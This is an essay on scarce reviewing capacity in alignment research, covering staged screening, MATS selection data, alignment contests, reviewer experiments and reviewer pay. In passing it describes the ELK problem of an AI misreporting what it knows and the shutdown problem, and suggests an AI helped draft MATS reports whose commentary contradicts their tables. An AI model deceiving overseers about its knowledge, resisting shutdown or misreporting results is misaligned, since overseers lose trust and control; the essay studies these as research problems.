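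For unusual work, nothing replaces reading some of the rejects, though an auditor with the same blind spots as the screener may miss the same good work. Two auditors from different schools of alignment research would be better, and the pieces they disagree about would deserve a second look. Delaying work that is hard to evaluate can also help. One LessWrong moderator preferred not to take fiction from new users, because it was impossible to tell from the first few paragraphs whether a story was any good and there was no time to read the rest. The moderator wanted them to post something easier to evaluate first. A volunteer with a long, strange theory of alignment could likewise start with one short result that a stranger can check.

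## How well does filtering in stages find the best candidates and entries?

A venue can put a second screen behind the first. In staged filtering, only submissions that pass one check go on to the next. Each check takes longer than the one before, so the busiest people see the fewest submissions. The total cost is

(number reaching stage 1 × cost per check) + (number reaching stage 2 × cost per check) + ...

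Pass rates for good work multiply across stages. If each stage passes 90 percent of good work, 81 percent remains after two stages and 59 percent after five.

In the invented example, a quick screen passed 90 percent of the 20 good submissions and 20 percent of the other 380, which left 94 pieces and 188 hours of senior reading. A second screen with the same pass rates, and with errors independent of the first screen's, would leave about 16 good pieces and 15 poor ones, or 63 hours of senior reading. It would save 125 senior hours and lose about two good pieces.

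With only 400 submissions, adding a second screen may do more harm than good, because the reviewers had 200 hours and could already read everything that passed the first. If 800 submissions of the same quality arrive, one screen passes 188, and the reviewers have time to read 100 of them and find about 19 good ones. With two screens, they have only 63 to read and find 32 good ones.

The order of the screens also affects the total reviewing time. If one screen takes 5 minutes per piece and the other takes 20, screening 400 submissions takes 65 hours with the quick one first and 141 hours with the slow one first. The same pieces pass in either order.

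### When both screens make the same mistakes

The 63-hour figure depends on the screens failing independently. If the second screener tends to repeat the first one's decisions, the second screen removes less.

| Second screen | Good pieces left | Poor pieces left | Senior hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 76 | 188 |
| Makes independent mistakes | 16 | 15 | 63 |
| Repeats the first decision half the time | 17 | 46 | 125 |
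| Always repeats the first decision | 18 | 76 | 188 |

Two runs of one AI model with the same instructions would come close to the bottom row. Their frequent agreement means that the second run was a waste of time, though organisers might find it reassuring. Correlated screens reject slightly fewer good submissions in total, but the good ones they reject are all of one kind, such as papers in poor English. A second screen is useful when it checks something the first did not.

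### How MATS got from 2,203 applicants to 126 offers

The most detailed public record of staged filtering in AI safety is about selecting people rather than work. The MATS fellowship reviewed all applications centrally for the first time for its summer 2026 cohort. Previously, each "stream" (a mentor or small group of mentors with their own projects) had reviewed its own applicants. MATS (2026) examined the results in 31 short reports.

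| Stage | Who or what judged | People left | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | | 2,203 | |
| Minimum standard | A language model | 1,991 | 90% |
| Detailed scoring | A language model, with rubrics | 804 | 40% |
| Work test, interview or other contact | Mentors | 519 | 65% |
| Ranking by at least one stream | Mentors | 189 | 36% |
| Offer | Mentors' rankings and available places | 126 | 67% |

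For the empirical track, which about three quarters of applicants chose, the detailed scoring produced one number:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

The technical execution score was 50 percent machine-learning engineering, 30 percent software engineering and 20 percent mathematics. MATS multiplied the research skills score by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the chosen streams, 0.85 if adjacent and 0.60 if distant. An applicant who scored 3 out of 4 for research skills, 2 for machine-learning engineering, 3 for software, 4 for mathematics and 2 for soft skills would total about 2.75 with directly relevant experience and about 2.15 with distant experience. The average in the last stage was 2.46, so the discount could matter a lot to a physicist or biologist who wants to move into alignment.

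People at MATS chose these weights by judgement. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* compared them with weights fitted to the mentors' choices. The fitted weights gave mathematics 23 percent of the total instead of 7 percent, and machine-learning engineering zero instead of 17.5 percent. They predicted the choices only slightly better, so the exact weights probably don't matter much.

The early stages saved mentors a lot of reading. People in the last stage applied to between eight and nine streams each on average, for a total of more than 9,000 applicant-stream pairs. At five minutes per pair, mentors would need over 750 hours to review them. If everyone who passed the first AI screen had gone straight to mentors and applied to as many streams each, mentors would have needed over 1,400 hours.

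### Did the score pick the people mentors wanted?

MATS measured this with AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen applicant whom mentors ranked had a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom they didn't. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and scores that always placed ranked applicants above unranked ones would give 1.

MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports an AUC of 0.82 for the score among all 1,683 empirical-track applicants and 0.68 among the 791 in the last stage. The higher figure is almost no evidence that the score works, because MATS used the score to decide which applicants mentors would see. Mentors can't rank applicants they never see, so every low scorer MATS held back counts as a correct prediction.

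If MATS had given each of the 1,683 candidates a random number and sent the 791 highest to mentors, who then picked 147 at random, the numbers would have had an AUC of 0.79 for predicting who was picked. In the real process, some low scorers reached mentors by other routes, but random picks by mentors would still have produced an AUC of about 0.7.

MATS rightly calls 0.68 the more realistic figure. Given one ranked and one unranked applicant from the last stage, the score places the ranked one higher about two times in three. That makes the score useful for deciding whom to read first, but a poor way to choose the final 126.

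The language model also advised on each pairing of applicant and stream. According to MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?*, it had recommended 97.7 percent of the pairs in which a stream went on to rank the applicant. Because it recommended 91 percent of all pairs, that figure is weak evidence of good screening. Streams ranked the applicant in about 6 percent of the pairs it strongly recommended, 2 percent of those it weakly recommended and under 1 percent of those it advised against. The advice was therefore somewhat informative about which applicants streams would rank, but mentors could see it when they made their choices, and some may simply have followed it.

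A test of research taste did better as a second screen. For the test, 393 applicants in the last stage evaluated a hypothetical research direction. In MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, the test predicted mentors' choices about as well as the main score did for the same people, with an AUC of 0.63 against 0.62. The two scores were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.03 (1 is perfect agreement), which is close to the independence that makes a second screen worthwhile. Mentors ranked 47 percent of the people in the test's top grade and 12 percent of those in the bottom one. Using both scores raised the AUC to about 0.67, a gain small enough that it could be chance.

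MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* found that mentors ranked almost 20 percent of the applicants who had a reference from an AI safety organisation and 7 percent of those who didn't. Only 250 of the 2,203 applicants had such a reference. They may well have been stronger candidates, since somebody in the field had already worked with them, but few outsiders can get one of these references however good they are.

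### Did the people mentors wanted do well?

A programme would ideally select the people who go on to do the best research, but mentors can only guess who they will be. For three earlier cohorts, MATS could compare applications with the ratings mentors gave fellows during the programme.

MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that the coding test predicted admission, with an AUC between 0.70 and 0.78, but its correlations with mentors' later ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02. Reviewers in those years used the test to choose people, which partly explains why it predicted admission. After its winter 2023–24 round, MATS had planned to screen more applicants for software engineering, but it now recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it.

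The rest of the application also predicted the ratings poorly. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tried to predict the ratings from coding scores, education, a count of each applicant's skills and, for the later two cohorts, reviewers' scores for qualities such as research independence. Together these explained 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in ratings in the three cohorts, respectively.

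Even those figures may be too high, because the samples had only 55 to 67 fellows. With nine features, as in the later cohorts, a model fitted and tested on the same fellows would appear to explain 14 to 17 percent of the variation even if every feature were a random number.

Mentors' ratings are an imperfect measure of research. Mentors scored fellows on four qualities, including research execution and knowledge of AI safety, but a single overall impression accounted for 60 to 70 percent of the variation. The average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across four cohorts, even though MATS changed how it selected people. MATS infers that the applicant pool limits quality more than the selection method does. But mentors may be comparing fellows with others in the same cohort, which would keep the average nearly constant whatever MATS did.

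### The applicants who have no ratings

Only people who got in have ratings, which can make a useful test look useless. Suppose that coding and research taste are unrelated among applicants, each is scored from 1 to 10, and ability is the sum of the two. Among all applicants, the correlation between coding and ability is 0.71. If only applicants with a total of at least 15 get in, anyone admitted with a 5 for coding must have a 10 for taste, while someone with a 10 for coding may have only a 5 for taste. The correlation among those admitted therefore drops to 0.50, even though coding matters as much as before. Noisy ratings would reduce it further.

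The coding results therefore show that MATS shouldn't use the test to choose between strong candidates, but they don't show what would happen if it admitted people who can't program.

The same gap makes it impossible to count the good people whom MATS rejected. Mentors ranked none of the 892 empirical-track applicants who stopped at the scoring stage, which was almost inevitable because those applicants didn't reach the mentors' stage. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* has rare data on some applicants who advanced despite failing on score. Neel Nanda runs his own selection process, and 23 of his trainees also went through the central one. Nine of them passed on score and 14 failed. At least one stream ranked five of the nine who passed (56 percent) and eight of the 14 who failed (57 percent).

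So for these people, passing the score cutoff made no difference to whether a mentor wanted them. But the sample is tiny, and Nanda may have ranked most of the eight himself, having already trained them. A better test would be to add 50 randomly chosen rejects to the mentors' piles without telling anyone. Reviewing them would take about 33 hours, at five minutes per review and eight streams per person. This would show how many rejects mentors want, but MATS would have to admit some of them to learn how they perform.

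### Who wrote the analysis, and can we trust it?

The reports are dated May 10, 2026 and unsigned. Their author writes as "I", had access to anonymised applicant data, and credits a colleague named Sanyu with some of the AI labelling. The author also mentions "project memory" and CLAUDE.md, the usual name for a file of instructions to Anthropic's coding assistant. An AI therefore probably did part of the work and may have drafted some of the text.

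This might explain why the commentary and the tables often disagree. The most serious case is in MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?*, which recommends a cut-off around the 30th to 40th percentile of the last stage. According to the commentary, people in the lowest tenths "essentially never get ranked" and the cut-off would exclude nobody with a real chance. But in the table, mentors ranked 19 percent of the lowest tenth and 30 percent of the third-lowest. A cut-off at the 30th percentile would have removed 32 of the 130 ranked people, or about a quarter. Some of them probably reached mentors because of a high coding score or a good match with a particular stream, and a strict cut-off would exclude people like them.

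The reported figures also conflict in smaller ways. MATS writes that mentors ranked 60 to 70 percent of the top tenth of empirical-track applicants, but its table gives 28.7 percent for the top fifth, so the figure for the top tenth can't be above about 57 percent. MATS also writes that applications explain less than 25 percent of the variation, but the table directly above lists 34 and 26 percent. Reports put the number of people in the last stage at 804, 1,059 or about 600. The 600 may refer only to the empirical track, but MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*, which gives the 1,059, doesn't reconcile that figure with the 804.

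The tables are probably more reliable than the commentary, since they were computed from the data and the commentary looks as if someone wrote it before checking the results. The advice about the cut-off in particular needs rechecking before MATS acts on it.

### Do filters for people work on research?

The arithmetic of filtering in stages is the same for applicants and papers, but the accuracy figures don't carry over from one to the other. A fellow's results depend partly on a mentor and a project that no application could describe, whereas a reader can check a finished paper.

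MATS has some evidence that judgements of people and judgements of their plans are only loosely linked. Fellows write a research plan during the programme, and reviewers score it. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports that the correlations between those scores and mentors' ratings of the same fellows were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three cohorts. The scores also didn't predict publications. Either the reviewers were judging something different from what mentors value, or one or both groups were mostly guessing. In both cases it would be a mistake to infer a plan's quality from its author's reputation as a fellow, or the reverse.

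A filter for work is also much easier to audit than a filter for people. Someone can read a rejected paper a year later and judge whether it was good, but the research that a rejected MATS applicant would have done as a fellow never happens. Auditing a filter for people means admitting some of those it rejected, which would cost MATS around $30,000 each.

But someone who reviews unsolicited work has to decide whether the problem it addresses matters. Mentors at MATS partly avoid this difficulty because they choose people to help with problems they have already decided are important.

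### A contest with a published test

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) largely avoided that difficulty in early 2022 by choosing the problem itself. It wanted a way to train an AI to report what it knows, a problem it called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. In ARC's running example, a thief has taken a diamond and tampered with the camera watching it. The picture still shows the diamond in place, but the AI knows it is gone. A badly trained AI might say the diamond is still there, as a person fooled by the picture would.

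The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had already listed ways earlier proposals could fail. Under the rules in its *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry earned at least $5,000 if it survived every failure on the list, so that ARC had to find a new kind of failure to break it. This resembled the tournament John Maxwell had suggested to Chris Leong, with ARC as the team trying to break the proposals.

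The first stage took none of ARC's time, because entrants could test their own ideas against the published list. In the next stage, entrants could email a rough outline, and ARC would try to reply, for example by saying "This qualifies" or that it couldn't easily understand the idea. When several people sent the same idea, ARC could post one public counterexample that all later entries had to overcome, so a single review might save dozens more.

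The Alignment Research Center (ARC) judged the entries to its ELK contest itself. It evaluated 30 proposals in a first round, which closed on January 14, and paid out $70,000 (*ELK First Round Contest Winners*). Most of the entries came in the following month. In total, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 (*ELK prize results*). The payments came to $274,000, or about $1,400 per entry received.

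ARC was surprised by how good the entries were. Several contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most entries explored approaches it had already considered. Sixteen people or teams won prizes with versions of the same strategy, rewarding the AI for answers that help a second AI. Counting good entries therefore overstates how much a contest discovers, because the tenth good version of an idea adds little to the first. Nobody won the $50,000 ARC had offered for an idea that was both new to ARC and especially promising.

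Even with such a clear test, ARC admitted that its standards had differed slightly between the two halves of the contest. It said it had "no doubt made plenty of mistakes" and didn't have time to correct them. It also warned that failing to win a prize didn't consistently mean a proposal lacked value, since some interesting entries failed the test.

### A contest that relied on judges

AI Alignment Awards ran contests on two problems. One was goal misgeneralization, in which an AI keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. The other was the shutdown problem, or how to build an AI that lets people switch it off. Entrants didn't need previous experience in AI safety. AI Alignment Awards offered up to $100,000 for exceptional work but expected most prizes to be between $1,000 and $20,000.

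AI Alignment Awards chose judges, including Richard Ngo, who were among the few people to have thought hard about these problems. That is sensible, but these are the people whose time is scarce. Akash (2023) announced the results that July in *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*. Of the 118 submissions, seven won final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000 and another five received honourable mentions of $1,000. The organisers evidently thought no entry deserved a prize near the maximum.

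About 6 percent of these entries won a main prize, compared with 16 percent in the ELK contest. The difference is weak evidence of which contest drew better work, because ARC paid for any proposal that passed its test, including ideas it already knew. The *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* had no fixed test. Its judges looked for essays that changed their own beliefs about AI, and the organisers acknowledged that another panel might have picked different winners.

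Some ELK prizewinners have stayed active in the field. Victoria Krakovna, Mary Phuong and Abram Demski were among the mentors people applied to for MATS's summer 2026 cohort. The contest was open to professionals as well as newcomers, so it should not be credited with discovering them. Holden Karnofsky also wrote successful proposals, but he was ineligible for the $15,000 that ARC would otherwise have awarded him in the first round because he sat on its board.

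Thane Ruthenis won an ELK prize and then $11,000 for an entry on goal misgeneralization. The two contests had different rules, so the fact that both picked him is slight evidence that they were measuring something real. To find out whether contests bring in new researchers, someone would have to compare what winners and people who narrowly lost did over the following years, counting only those who weren't already working on alignment.

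### Would four-week trials be better?

Some employers John Teichman interviewed for MATS Research suggested a different kind of stage, a four-week work trial whose only purpose is to find people worth hiring. They thought it could assess four to five times as many candidates as a three-month fellowship, though it would produce less research. But some employers had found even the three-month fellowship too short.

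Only three four-week trials fit into 12 weeks, so running them one after another can't produce a gain that large. The rest would have to come from mentors taking on more people at once, presumably giving each less attention.

Whether the trials help also depends on what follows them. Suppose that one candidate in ten is a capable independent researcher. A 12-week fellowship approves 90 percent of the capable candidates and 10 percent of the others. A four-week trial is less accurate, approving 70 percent of the capable candidates and 20 percent of the others. Mentors have time for 240 person-weeks of supervision.

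| Plan | Capable people approved | Others approved |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people for 12 weeks | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 60 people for 4 weeks | 4.2 | 10.8 |
| 40 people for 4 weeks, then the 10 who pass for 8 more | 2.5 | 0.7 |

Short trials alone find the most capable people, but almost three quarters of their approvals are mistakes. Such a list would not suit an employer with nobody free to supervise weak recruits. With the same amount of supervision, the combined plan finds more capable people than the 12-week fellowship and makes fewer mistakes. These accuracy figures are invented, and the combined plan assumes that the second verdict doesn't depend on the first. A mentor who liked someone in week four may find it hard to change their mind by week 12, so a different person should make the final decision.

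Programmes have already tried forms of staged filtering. Evan Hubinger cut a group of 14 to seven after the first stage and gave those who remained more time. Neel Nanda used a month-long remote phase and a research sprint to help decide whom to admit in MATS's winter 2023–24 round.

Mentors may like short trials less than employers do, because someone who leaves after a month has barely learned the code and can't have helped much with the mentor's research. The trials are also risky for candidates. In the combined plan, 30 of the 40 would leave after four weeks, and few people with a job or a family can take that risk. Paying all 40 MATS's stipend of $5,000 a month would cost $200,000 for the first stage alone. A volunteer could keep their job and do the trial in the evenings, but at ten hours a week the same 160 hours would take 16 weeks, which is longer than a whole SPAR round.

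## Can more people be trained or paid to review?

Screening makes better use of senior reviewers' hours. Training or paying more people to review would add hours, provided the new reviewers judge work well enough. Comparing their verdicts with those of experienced reviewers is an imperfect test of this, because experienced reviewers often disagree with each other.

### How often do experienced reviewers disagree?

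The NeurIPS experiments of 2014 and 2021 measured how often two committees disagree about the same paper. In 2021 the organisers chose 10 percent of submissions at random, assigned each two area chairs (the senior people who recommend decisions) and twice the usual number of reviewers, and split them at random into two committees. Neither committee knew about the other. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of 882 papers, or 23 percent. In 2014 they disagreed on 43 of 166, or 26 percent.

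The 2021 figure looks better than it is. NeurIPS rejects most papers, so two committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would still have agreed 65 percent of the time. The 882 papers also include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, and each counts as an agreement. The committees disagreed on 27 percent of the other 764.

Many of the disputed papers could have gone either way. Area chairs could mark decisions they were willing to change, and if those count as agreeing with the other committee, disagreement falls to 16 percent. The organisers later showed senior committee members the other committee's reviews and heard back about 99 of the 203 papers. In 48 percent of the answers, the respondent called the paper borderline. In 45 percent they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7 percent they sided with the other one. But sometimes one committee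 had found a wrong proof or a very similar earlier paper that the other had missed, and more careful checking could have settled those cases.

The committees agreed least about which papers were best. One picked 29 for talks or other special attention and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) looked back at the 2014 experiment and found that accepted papers with higher scores did not get more citations. It concluded that the reviewers had been better at spotting poor papers than good ones, and that about half the variation in scores came from subjective opinion. Citations are a rough measure of a paper's worth, but the small overlap and the citation result both suggest that new reviewers could help weed out bad work long before anyone should trust them to pick the best.

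Large conferences have recruited thousands of less experienced reviewers without any clear rise in disagreement. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used the scores of 36,113 ICLR papers to estimate how often a second committee would have decided differently. The estimate was 20 to 25 percent between 2017 and 2025, with no reliable trend, although submissions grew about 24-fold. The method probably underestimates disagreement, because when Huang tested it on the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, it predicted 22 percent and the true figure was 27 percent. A small rise in disagreement is also hard to rule out, because far more authors now withdraw their papers before a decision.

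A trainee can't be expected to agree with a senior reviewer more often than another senior reviewer would. Measuring agreement is also a slow way to test a trainee. Suppose a good trainee would disagree with a senior reviewer on 23 percent of papers and a mediocre one on 30 percent. Over 50 papers, the good trainee would disagree on 11 or 12 and the mediocre one on 15. Chance could easily produce that gap, and a senior reviewer would have to read all 50 papers. Planting known errors in a few papers and counting how many the trainee finds would be quicker, although it wouldn't test research taste.

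### Alignment researchers disagree about more than papers

Alignment researchers also disagree about how much of the problem remains. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit an AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and thinks current methods will be enough. David Dalrymple, who directs a research programme at a British government agency, now puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 5–8 percent even if alignment research makes no further progress, down from 40–50 percent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, still fears that researchers won't have enough time to learn from their mistakes.

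Garriga-Alonso could think a careful paper about a speculative danger from future systems is pointless, while Yudkowsky could think the same paper is urgent. Training would not resolve this disagreement, because neither would be making a reviewing mistake.

People in the field don't agree on who counts as a senior reviewer. When AI Alignment Awards announced its contest judges, one critic quickly looked up four of them and found only one first-author paper at a top machine-learning conference among them. The critic thought highly of at least one judge, but said the panel would look very odd to machine-learning researchers. The organisers had instead chosen people who had thought hard about the contest problems. Anyone designing a training scheme would have to decide which kind of reviewer to train, and the trainees would probably inherit their teachers' views about what matters.

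### Picking good novices and helping them

ICML, another large machine-learning conference, tried out novice reviewers in 2020. In *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences*, Stelmakh, Nihar Shah and colleagues (2020) invited master's students and junior PhD students at five leading US universities to review one paper each. Those who wrote strong reviews would join the conference's reviewers. About 200 people signed up, and 134 handed in a review of one of 19 test papers. The team picked the best 52 reviewers, partly using ratings from the papers' authors. Only 12 percent of the 52 had the publications and reviewing experience that ICML normally required of self-nominated reviewers.

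Each recruit then reviewed three real submissions, with a senior researcher available to answer questions. The team sent recruits examples of how to lead a discussion and asked them to correct common faults in their first drafts, such as writing about the authors instead of the paper. Afterwards, meta-reviewers, who each oversee about 20 submissions, rated the reviews without knowing which came from recruits.

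| Measure | Recruits | Other ICML reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Review quality, rated from 1 to 3 | 2.26 | 2.08 |
| Average length in characters | 4,759 | 2,858 |
| Handed in at least one review on time | 92% | 81% |
| Revised their review after the authors replied | 61% | 43% |
| Own expertise, self-rated from 1 to 4 | 2.83 | 2.98 |

The recruits also scored higher than regular reviewers from the same five universities, who averaged 2.11. But the recruits had an easier job, with three papers each instead of an average of 5.4, and those papers matched their interests better. They may also have tried harder because it was their first time reviewing. At NeurIPS in 2020, first-time reviewers wrote better reviews than people who had done it before. ICML didn't define quality for its meta-reviewers, so some may have rewarded length, and nobody tested whether the recruits' verdicts were right.

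Short courses have a weaker record. Sara Schroter and colleagues reported in 2004 that short training had only a slight effect on review quality in a randomised trial at the BMJ, a medical journal. A later Cochrane review of reviewer-training trials found little or no improvement.

One likely reason for the difference is that a course tries to improve everyone who attends, whereas ICML took about a quarter of those who signed up, after seeing each of them write a review. ICML also gave its recruits advice on real reviews while they could still change them. It had no comparison group of selected recruits without mentoring, so we can't separate the effects of selection and mentoring. Selection probably mattered more, because mentoring all 52 recruits took only about half as much effort as one meta-reviewer's job.

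That means it takes very little senior time. If a meta-reviewer's job takes 40 hours, the mentoring took 20. Running the selection took one organiser another two to four days and the conference's chairs a few hours. The total comes to roughly an hour per recruit, not counting the time authors spent rating reviews. In return, the authors received about seven reviews per paper, and one author said most were clearly more useful than those from a top conference.

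An alignment programme could copy this with 20 unpublished drafts and a call for volunteers. It shouldn't expect equally good results, since ICML's recruits came from some of the best computer science departments in the world. But Stelmakh and colleagues suggest having junior reviewers check proofs and other technical details while senior reviewers judge the likely impact, which would suit alignment well. A recruit could run the missing random-direction control in the invented honesty experiment, and the senior reviewer would then only have to decide whether the result mattered.

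### Can contributors review one another?

Mutual review is attractive because the supply of reviewers grows with the number of submissions. If each of the 400 authors in the invented example spent two hours on each of two other submissions, every submission would get two reviews, and the authors would provide 1,600 hours of reviewing, compared with 200 from the senior reviewers.

NeurIPS has for years recruited reviewers from among the people who submit papers. In 2016, according to Stelmakh and colleagues, it asked each submitting team to nominate one member as a reviewer. These nominees made up 1,176 of the 3,242 reviewers, and 70 percent of them were PhD students. Their scores were similar to those of invited reviewers, though slightly harsher on clarity. In 2020, meta-reviewers rated reviews by submitting authors only marginally lower than the rest.

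Volunteers may not do as well, because far fewer of them are experts. If submitters review each other's work and only one submission in 20 is good, assigning two reviewers at random would send about 90 percent of the good pieces to two people whose own submissions were poor. Someone who had a chatbot write a paper may well have it write the review too. Authors competing for limited places also have a reason to mark each other down.

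Experience matters in reviewing, even among professionals. The European Southern Observatory tried having astronomers review one another's proposals for telescope time, and the team wrote that graduate students "seem to be unable to provide very useful comments". Stelmakh and colleagues quote this remark alongside the finding that guidance helps novices write better reviews.

Alignment researchers tried mutual review after ILIAD, a 2024 conference on the more mathematical and conceptual side of the field. The organisers asked each person who submitted a paper to review two other papers, chosen at random. They admit in *Proceedings of ILIAD* that people therefore often reviewed work outside their expertise, and that a consistent standard was hard to keep. They took more than eight months to publish nine papers, a delay they called silly, though they thought the papers were good.

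Random assignment looks like the easiest of these problems to fix. ICML let its recruits say which papers they wanted to review, and nearly all the recruits got papers they had asked for. Mutual review could also serve as a first screen, with senior reviewers reading what passes. Volunteers might do at least as well as the screen in the invented example, which rejected half the good work and passed a fifth of the rest but still doubled the number of good pieces that senior reviewers found.

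### How long does a trainee take to repay the training?

Learning to judge alignment research properly would take far more than an hour of a senior person's time. Suppose, as another invented example, that a senior reviewer spends 30 hours training someone, perhaps by going through a dozen papers with them and comparing notes. The trainee then takes over two hours of reviewing a week. The time to break even is

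weeks to repay = senior hours spent on training ÷ senior hours saved per week

which comes to 15 weeks. A three-month programme lasts about 13, so even if the trainee had finished training on the first day, the senior reviewer would still be four hours down at the end. After a year of reviewing, the senior reviewer would be 74 hours ahead.

| Invented case | Training hours per lasting reviewer | Hours saved per week | Weeks to repay |
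|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee stays and works alone | 30 | 2 | 15 |
| Senior reviewer checks the work for half an hour a week | 30 | 1.5 | 20 |
| Half the trainees quit after training | 60 | 2 | 30 |
| Both | 60 | 1.5 | 40 |

There is a serious risk that trained reviewers will quit, because learning to judge research well also makes them good candidates for research jobs. Their leaving may be very good for the field, but it doesn't shorten the review queue. A programme that wants more reviewers should therefore ask trainees to commit for a year, or start with people who need less training. SPAR, for example, accepts mentors who have recently finished a MATS fellowship.

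A trainee also has to replace a regular reviewer to save reviewers' time. ICML's recruits were added to papers that already had three regular reviewers each, so they may have improved the decisions, but they saved those reviewers no time.

### A journal built around scarce reviewers

The in-depth reviews that Shimi, Collman and Perret published on the Alignment Forum in 2021 didn't become a regular service. One reason may be that a public review takes longer than private feedback, as Rohin Shah has estimated.

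The Alignment Journal, which grew out of the ILIAD conference, is a more ambitious attempt. Its founders think unpaid committees use scarce reviewing time badly. The journal first took submissions from authors it had invited. On October 22, 2026, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that anyone could submit. One of its eight senior editors is Jan Kulveit, who described the shortage in 2019.

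The journal needs much less reviewing because it limits what it accepts. It publishes theorems, formal frameworks and precise conceptual arguments, and a paper's main claim should still matter without any particular model, dataset or benchmark. Experiments are welcome as tests of such a claim. Editors look for correctness and insight, and the paper should be the most valuable thing at least some alignment researchers could read now.

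They decline many common kinds of paper without review, including new benchmarks, evaluations with no theoretical advance, research agendas without a strong technical or conceptual contribution, and interpretability results that make no formal claim about what such findings can establish. They would decline the invented honesty experiment even after its author had repaired it. They would also decline much of what newcomers produce, since so many newcomers start with interpretability. Jess Riedel, one of the two managing editors, expects to reject weak submissions by hand at first, so reviewers will rarely see them.

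Submissions must also already be on arXiv or one of a few similar archives, and a LessWrong post doesn't count. A first-time author whose paper belongs on arXiv therefore needs an established author's endorsement before the journal's reviewers can read it. The journal may do little for the typical volunteer even if it turns out to be very good for alignment theory.

The journal also promises a public summary by a reviewer, or "reviewer abstract", for each accepted paper. The organisers tried these out in 2025 at ODYSSEY, the second ILIAD conference, and suggested a length of 150 to 500 words. One reviewer explained what was new in a paper on decision theory, then warned that its theorems relied on strong assumptions and that readers hoping for surprising mathematics might be disappointed by the proofs. If 50 people each save an hour by reading such a summary, it saves more time than even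 a very long review takes. The organisers had worried that authors and reviewers would fight over the wording, but there was very little conflict.

Rejected papers don't get one, so a reader who comes across a rejected paper elsewhere has no way to benefit from the reviewers' work.

### What the journal pays

ODYSSEY also tested payment. The organisers offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and another $100 for writing the reviewer abstract. Papers averaged two and a half reviews at about $300 each, and the total cost per paper was around $850. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer authors after the conference. This is weak evidence about the effect of money, because everyone had a conference deadline, there was no unpaid group for comparison, and the organisers described the trial before they had paid anyone or asked reviewers for their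 views on the scheme.

The journal plans to pay much more, at roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. Its founders proposed this starting formula:

pay = ($100 + $20 per page) × 2 if the review is excellent + $100 for each week before the four-week deadline + $300 for the reviewer abstract

A standard review of a 20-page paper would earn $600 if the review arrived a week early. An excellent one that arrived two weeks early and included the abstract would earn $1,500. The founders think an average of about $3,000 per paper is reasonable, since a typical US research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

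It is still a lot of money for volunteer research, about as much as an extra AI Safety Camp project with a whole team. Reviewing the 94 pieces that passed the better screen in the invented example would cost $282,000 at the journal's rate.

The formula could also distort what editors and reviewers do. Paying by the page gives editors on a budget a reason to prefer short papers, which the founders think may be appropriate because long papers take more work to review. The bonus for excellence is riskier because editors might mistake length for quality, as ICML's meta-reviewers may have done. If they do, reviewers will learn to write longer reviews, which a chatbot can help them do. The founders say they will change or drop the payments if they see bad effects.

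Payment hadn't filled every reviewer position when the Alignment Journal opened. In late October 2026 its website listed four papers under review, which needed nine reviewers and had three. Two papers had none. Visitors to the site could nominate themselves for the open positions. Some of the papers may have only just arrived, so the vacancies don't show that paying reviewers has failed.

Speed will be a better test. The founders hope eventually to publish papers about a month after submission, and have promised to release figures on turnaround times and reviewers' workloads. A turnaround close to that would be a large improvement on the eight months that the first ILIAD papers took.

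### Does pay create reviewing hours or move them?

Pay seems to get more reviews done, though not many more. *Critical Care Medicine*, a medical journal, offered reviewers $250 in alternate two-week periods and nothing in the others. Cotton, Alam and colleagues report in *Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal* that 50 percent of invitations led to a finished review with the offer and 42 percent without it. Paid reviews arrived about a day sooner. Editors rated paid and unpaid reviews equally good, but left about a third of the reviews unrated.

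The journal also had to pay people who would have reviewed for nothing, so each extra review cost it about $1,600. That figure is uncertain, because with 715 invitations the true effect of payment could be close to zero or twice the estimate. In an earlier experiment at an economics journal, a $100 gift card cut the median review time by eight days. The Alignment Journal is offering two to eight times what *Critical Care Medicine* did, so it may get a stronger response.

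Paying reviewers can get a journal more reviews without increasing the total hours spent on alignment. Suppose a careful review of a long theoretical paper takes ten hours. A full-time alignment researcher who does it during the working week takes those hours from their own alignment research, while a mathematician who would otherwise have worked on number theory adds ten hours to the field for the same fee.

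The journal's founders would accept researchers spending some of their research time on review. They think researchers should vary in how much they review, from none of their working hours to a quarter, but that it would be bad for people to give up research and review full-time. Someone who moved from 5 percent to 25 percent would do eight more hours of review in a 40-hour week and eight fewer hours of research.

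Reviewing can be worth a researcher's time if the submissions are good enough. In the invented example, the better screen cuts the reading time per good piece from 40 hours to between ten and eleven, so reviewing would make sense for many more researchers. But it isn't worth paying someone to review if they could do better research themselves in the same ten hours.

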